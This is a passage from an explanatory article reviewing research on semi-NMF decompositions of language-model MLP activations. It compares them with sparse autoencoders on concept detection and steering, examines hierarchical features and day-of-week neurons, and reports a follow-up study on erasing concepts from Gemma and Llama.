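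Shafran and colleagues compared these features with 100 random latents per layer from large public SAEs: Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. They plotted the scores and described semi-NMF as comparable or better. However, several differences between the two sets of features could have affected the scores. The public SAEs decomposed MLP outputs instead of neuron activations, and their descriptions came from Neuronpedia, an online database of features. The semi-NMF features came from sentences written to display clear concepts, and the same model later wrote the test sentences.

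The other comparison controls for the data and the number of features. Semi-NMF did better than SAEs with 100 latents trained on the neuron activations of the same 200 sentences. The team trained 252 SAEs for this baseline and evaluated 2,520 checkpoints, but weak sparsity still produced overly dense latents, and strong sparsity produced many dead ones. This suggests that semi-NMF suits small datasets better, since SAEs normally learn from far more text.

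### Steering with a feature or its negative

To test steering, Shafran and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma the prompt "I think that" and added a feature's direction f during generation. They tried seven strengths, each with f and with −f, and sampled eight continuations per setting, 112 in all. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency. The main score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings, and each feature received the score of its best setting. On 50 examples, human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with GPT-4o-mini's.

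The supervised baseline was difference-in-means, which needs labelled examples. It averages the model's internal vectors over text with a concept and over text without it, then subtracts:

f = average with the concept − average without the concept

Here each average covered the tokens of 72 generated sentences. The labels fix the sign, so adding f should promote the concept. But f also includes any other difference between the two sets. If sentences about charity mention money more often than the neutral ones, the charity direction will also partly represent money.

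Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means. These comparisons also appear as graphs. The tables for semi-NMF on Llama show modest effects, with an average score of 0.10 out of 2 in the first layer, 0.31 in layer 16 and 0.45 in layer 23, the best of the five layers tested. In early layers, steered text often expressed the concept but was less fluent.

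A nonnegative code fixes which inputs count as containing a feature f, but it does not determine whether f makes related words more or less likely. Shafran and colleagues tried both f and −f because some features may suppress a concept. They do not report how often −f worked better. In the later layers, the labels also make the direction unclear, because GPT-4o-mini based them on both the tokens that f promotes most and those it suppresses most. If a label describes the suppressed tokens, −f will promote them.

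### Seven days and their shared neurons

Shafran and colleagues also factorized the features themselves. If D₀ and C₀ are the first dictionary and codes, a second semi-NMF writes D₀ ≈ D₁C₁ with fewer atoms, so that:

X ≈ D₁C₁C₀

They repeated this with 400, 200, 100 and 50 atoms, then adjusted all the factors together by gradient descent. On sentences about time in GPT-2 Small, features for Saturday and Sunday merged into one for the weekend, and features for individual days eventually merged into "day of week". This merging resembles the reverse of feature splitting in SAEs.

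Because the codes are nonnegative, their products are too. If a token contains "Saturday" and "Saturday" links to "weekend", the link can only add to the token's weekend code. With signed codes, different links could cancel, and two negative links would combine into a positive one.

However, any factorization into fewer features has to merge some of them, whether or not the resulting hierarchy reflects the MLP. To test whether it does, the researchers built a broader dataset of 873 sentences and factorized it into 500 features, then 200. They steered with each child feature and noted the ten tokens whose probability scores, or logits, rose most. On average, 46% of these tokens in Llama and 37% in Gemma were also among the 50 that the parent promoted most. When unrelated features replaced the parents, the overlap was 5% in Llama and 0% in Gemma.

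The test does not establish Shafran and colleagues' conclusion that the hierarchy is a property of the MLP and not an artifact of semi-NMF. The least-squares update makes each parent a weighted sum of lower-level features, so a parent should promote some of its children's tokens even if the children have nothing in common. A stricter control would add up randomly chosen features and measure how well the sum covers them.

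The analysis of individual neurons is stronger evidence. The atoms for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers amplified each group separately and measured the change in the logit for each day:

| Neurons amplified | Change for the matching day | Change for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
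| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all days | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |

The shared neurons promote all seven days, and the other neurons distinguish between them mostly by suppression. Tuesday's own neurons barely raise "Tuesday" but lower each of the other six days by more than 2. So a feature with a nonnegative code can still affect the output largely by subtraction. Together, the groups resemble an average and a set of contrasts, as in PCA, more than separate parts.

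In this analysis, the factorization repeated the shared core in the atom for each day instead of giving it a separate atom. NMF did the same with the torso of the stick figures. The intervention shows that the core has an effect of its own, but its presence in all seven atoms may result from the factorization.

### Codes of either sign

Shafran and colleagues cite Lee and Seung's argument that nonnegativity encourages additive, interpretable parts, but they did not test it. In their appendices, they varied the starting values, the number of features and the share of neurons kept, and they mention that a different optimizer performed about equally well, but the codes were nonnegative in every version. They left out PCA and ICA because earlier studies had found them worse than SAEs at steering, so the comparison includes no unsupervised method with signed codes.

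The appendices do show some effect of sparsity. These are averages over the layers tested in Llama:

| Neurons kept in each atom | Concept detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.22 |

The 1% setting gave the best steering scores, or tied for best, in all five layers. For detection, 10% scored highest in four of six layers, although Shafran and colleagues call 1% optimal there too. The starting values made little difference to either test, which shows that different starts lead to similarly good features. The features themselves may still differ, because semi-NMF has a unique solution only under special conditions.

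Both methods have the same sign rules, so those rules can't explain the advantage over SAEs. The advantage could come from sparse atoms, the optimization, or how the features and labels were chosen. Neither test used the nonnegative codes to score new text. Detection used cosine similarity and steering used the direction f, both of which exist for any signed factorization.

Nonnegative codes make features easier to label, because each feature has one list of strongest contexts. A signed feature would have two, and its description might have to cover unrelated things. Nonnegative codes also restrict which dictionaries are possible, especially when the atoms must be sparse. Without sparsity, adding one atom equal to minus the sum of the others is enough to remove all negative codes. But the sum of 99 sparse atoms may use most of the neurons, which the 1% rule would forbid. Adding a negated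 copy of each atom is still allowed, since the copy uses the same neurons, but this doubles the number of atoms.

A direct test would therefore compare 100 signed features with both 100 and 200 nonnegative ones, keeping the same data and the same 1% rule. It would require changing only the update for the codes to ordinary least squares:

C ← (DᵀD)⁻¹DᵀX

### Erasing concepts from a model

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) later used both kinds of code in different parts of the model. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, they tried to remove knowledge of 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and uranium, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They applied semi-NMF to MLP activations, using 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones. For the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, they used the least-squares update above, with a small constant for numerical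 stability, and kept only the 1% of tokens with the largest absolute codes for each feature.

In the MLPs, they selected features whose codes were on average more than twice as high for tokens found only in the concept sentences as for tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then checked whether each feature matched the concept. To erase a feature, they removed its direction from the MLP's weights. With f̂ as the direction scaled to length one and δ as the strength of the edit, the basic operation is:

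W ← W − δ(Wf̂)f̂ᵀ

Replacing f̂ with −f̂ changes nothing, because the two minus signs cancel. The embedding edit subtracts each selected feature's code times its atom, and this product is also unchanged if both change sign. The edits therefore do not depend on a feature's orientation, although the sign constraint can influence which features the method finds.

The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concept, where 25% is chance, and about similar topics that the model should still know. RMU and CRISP are existing methods that fine-tune the model. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for the concept towards random ones, while CRISP suppresses selected SAE latents.

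| Method | Gemma, erased / similar | Llama, erased / similar |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 73% / 89% | 84% / 92% |
| Embeddings only, signed codes | 49% / 86% | 46% / 85% |
| MLPs only, semi-NMF | 44% / 70% | 44% / 75% |
| Embeddings and MLPs | 38% / 78% | 29% / 76% |
| RMU | 43% / 72% | 23% / 78% |
| CRISP | 33% / 71% | 37% / 77% |

Semi-NMF alone was the weakest of the three MLP methods, though RMU was about as weak on Gemma. The signed factorization erased almost as much and did less damage to similar topics. This shows that a factorization can find useful features without nonnegative codes, but not that signed codes are better, since the embeddings may be a safer place to edit.

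The combined method was the hardest to undo. When Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on text about the concept that did not contain the answers, accuracy on Llama rose to only 35%, compared with 70% for RMU and 76% for CRISP. Adding the embedding edit to RMU and CRISP lowered their accuracy to 47% and 52%, so the embedding edit accounted for much of the robustness.

### Hundreds of features

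Shafran and colleagues tested at most 400 features per layer in their main experiments and 500 in the test of the hierarchy. Public SAEs have tens of thousands, and scaling up semi-NMF is difficult. An SAE computes a token's code when needed and can then discard it, but semi-NMF stores the codes for all tokens and updates them repeatedly. With 16,000 features and 100 million tokens, those codes would contain 1.6 trillion numbers. Even on the 200 sentences, semi-NMF took more than 3,000 iterations on average to converge from random starting values, and about 1,500 from k-means clusters.

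Shafran and colleagues presented the study at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. In their survey, Barez and colleagues judge semi-NMF competitive with SAEs in small evaluations but note that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. Or Shafran and Mor Geva co-wrote both the study and the survey.
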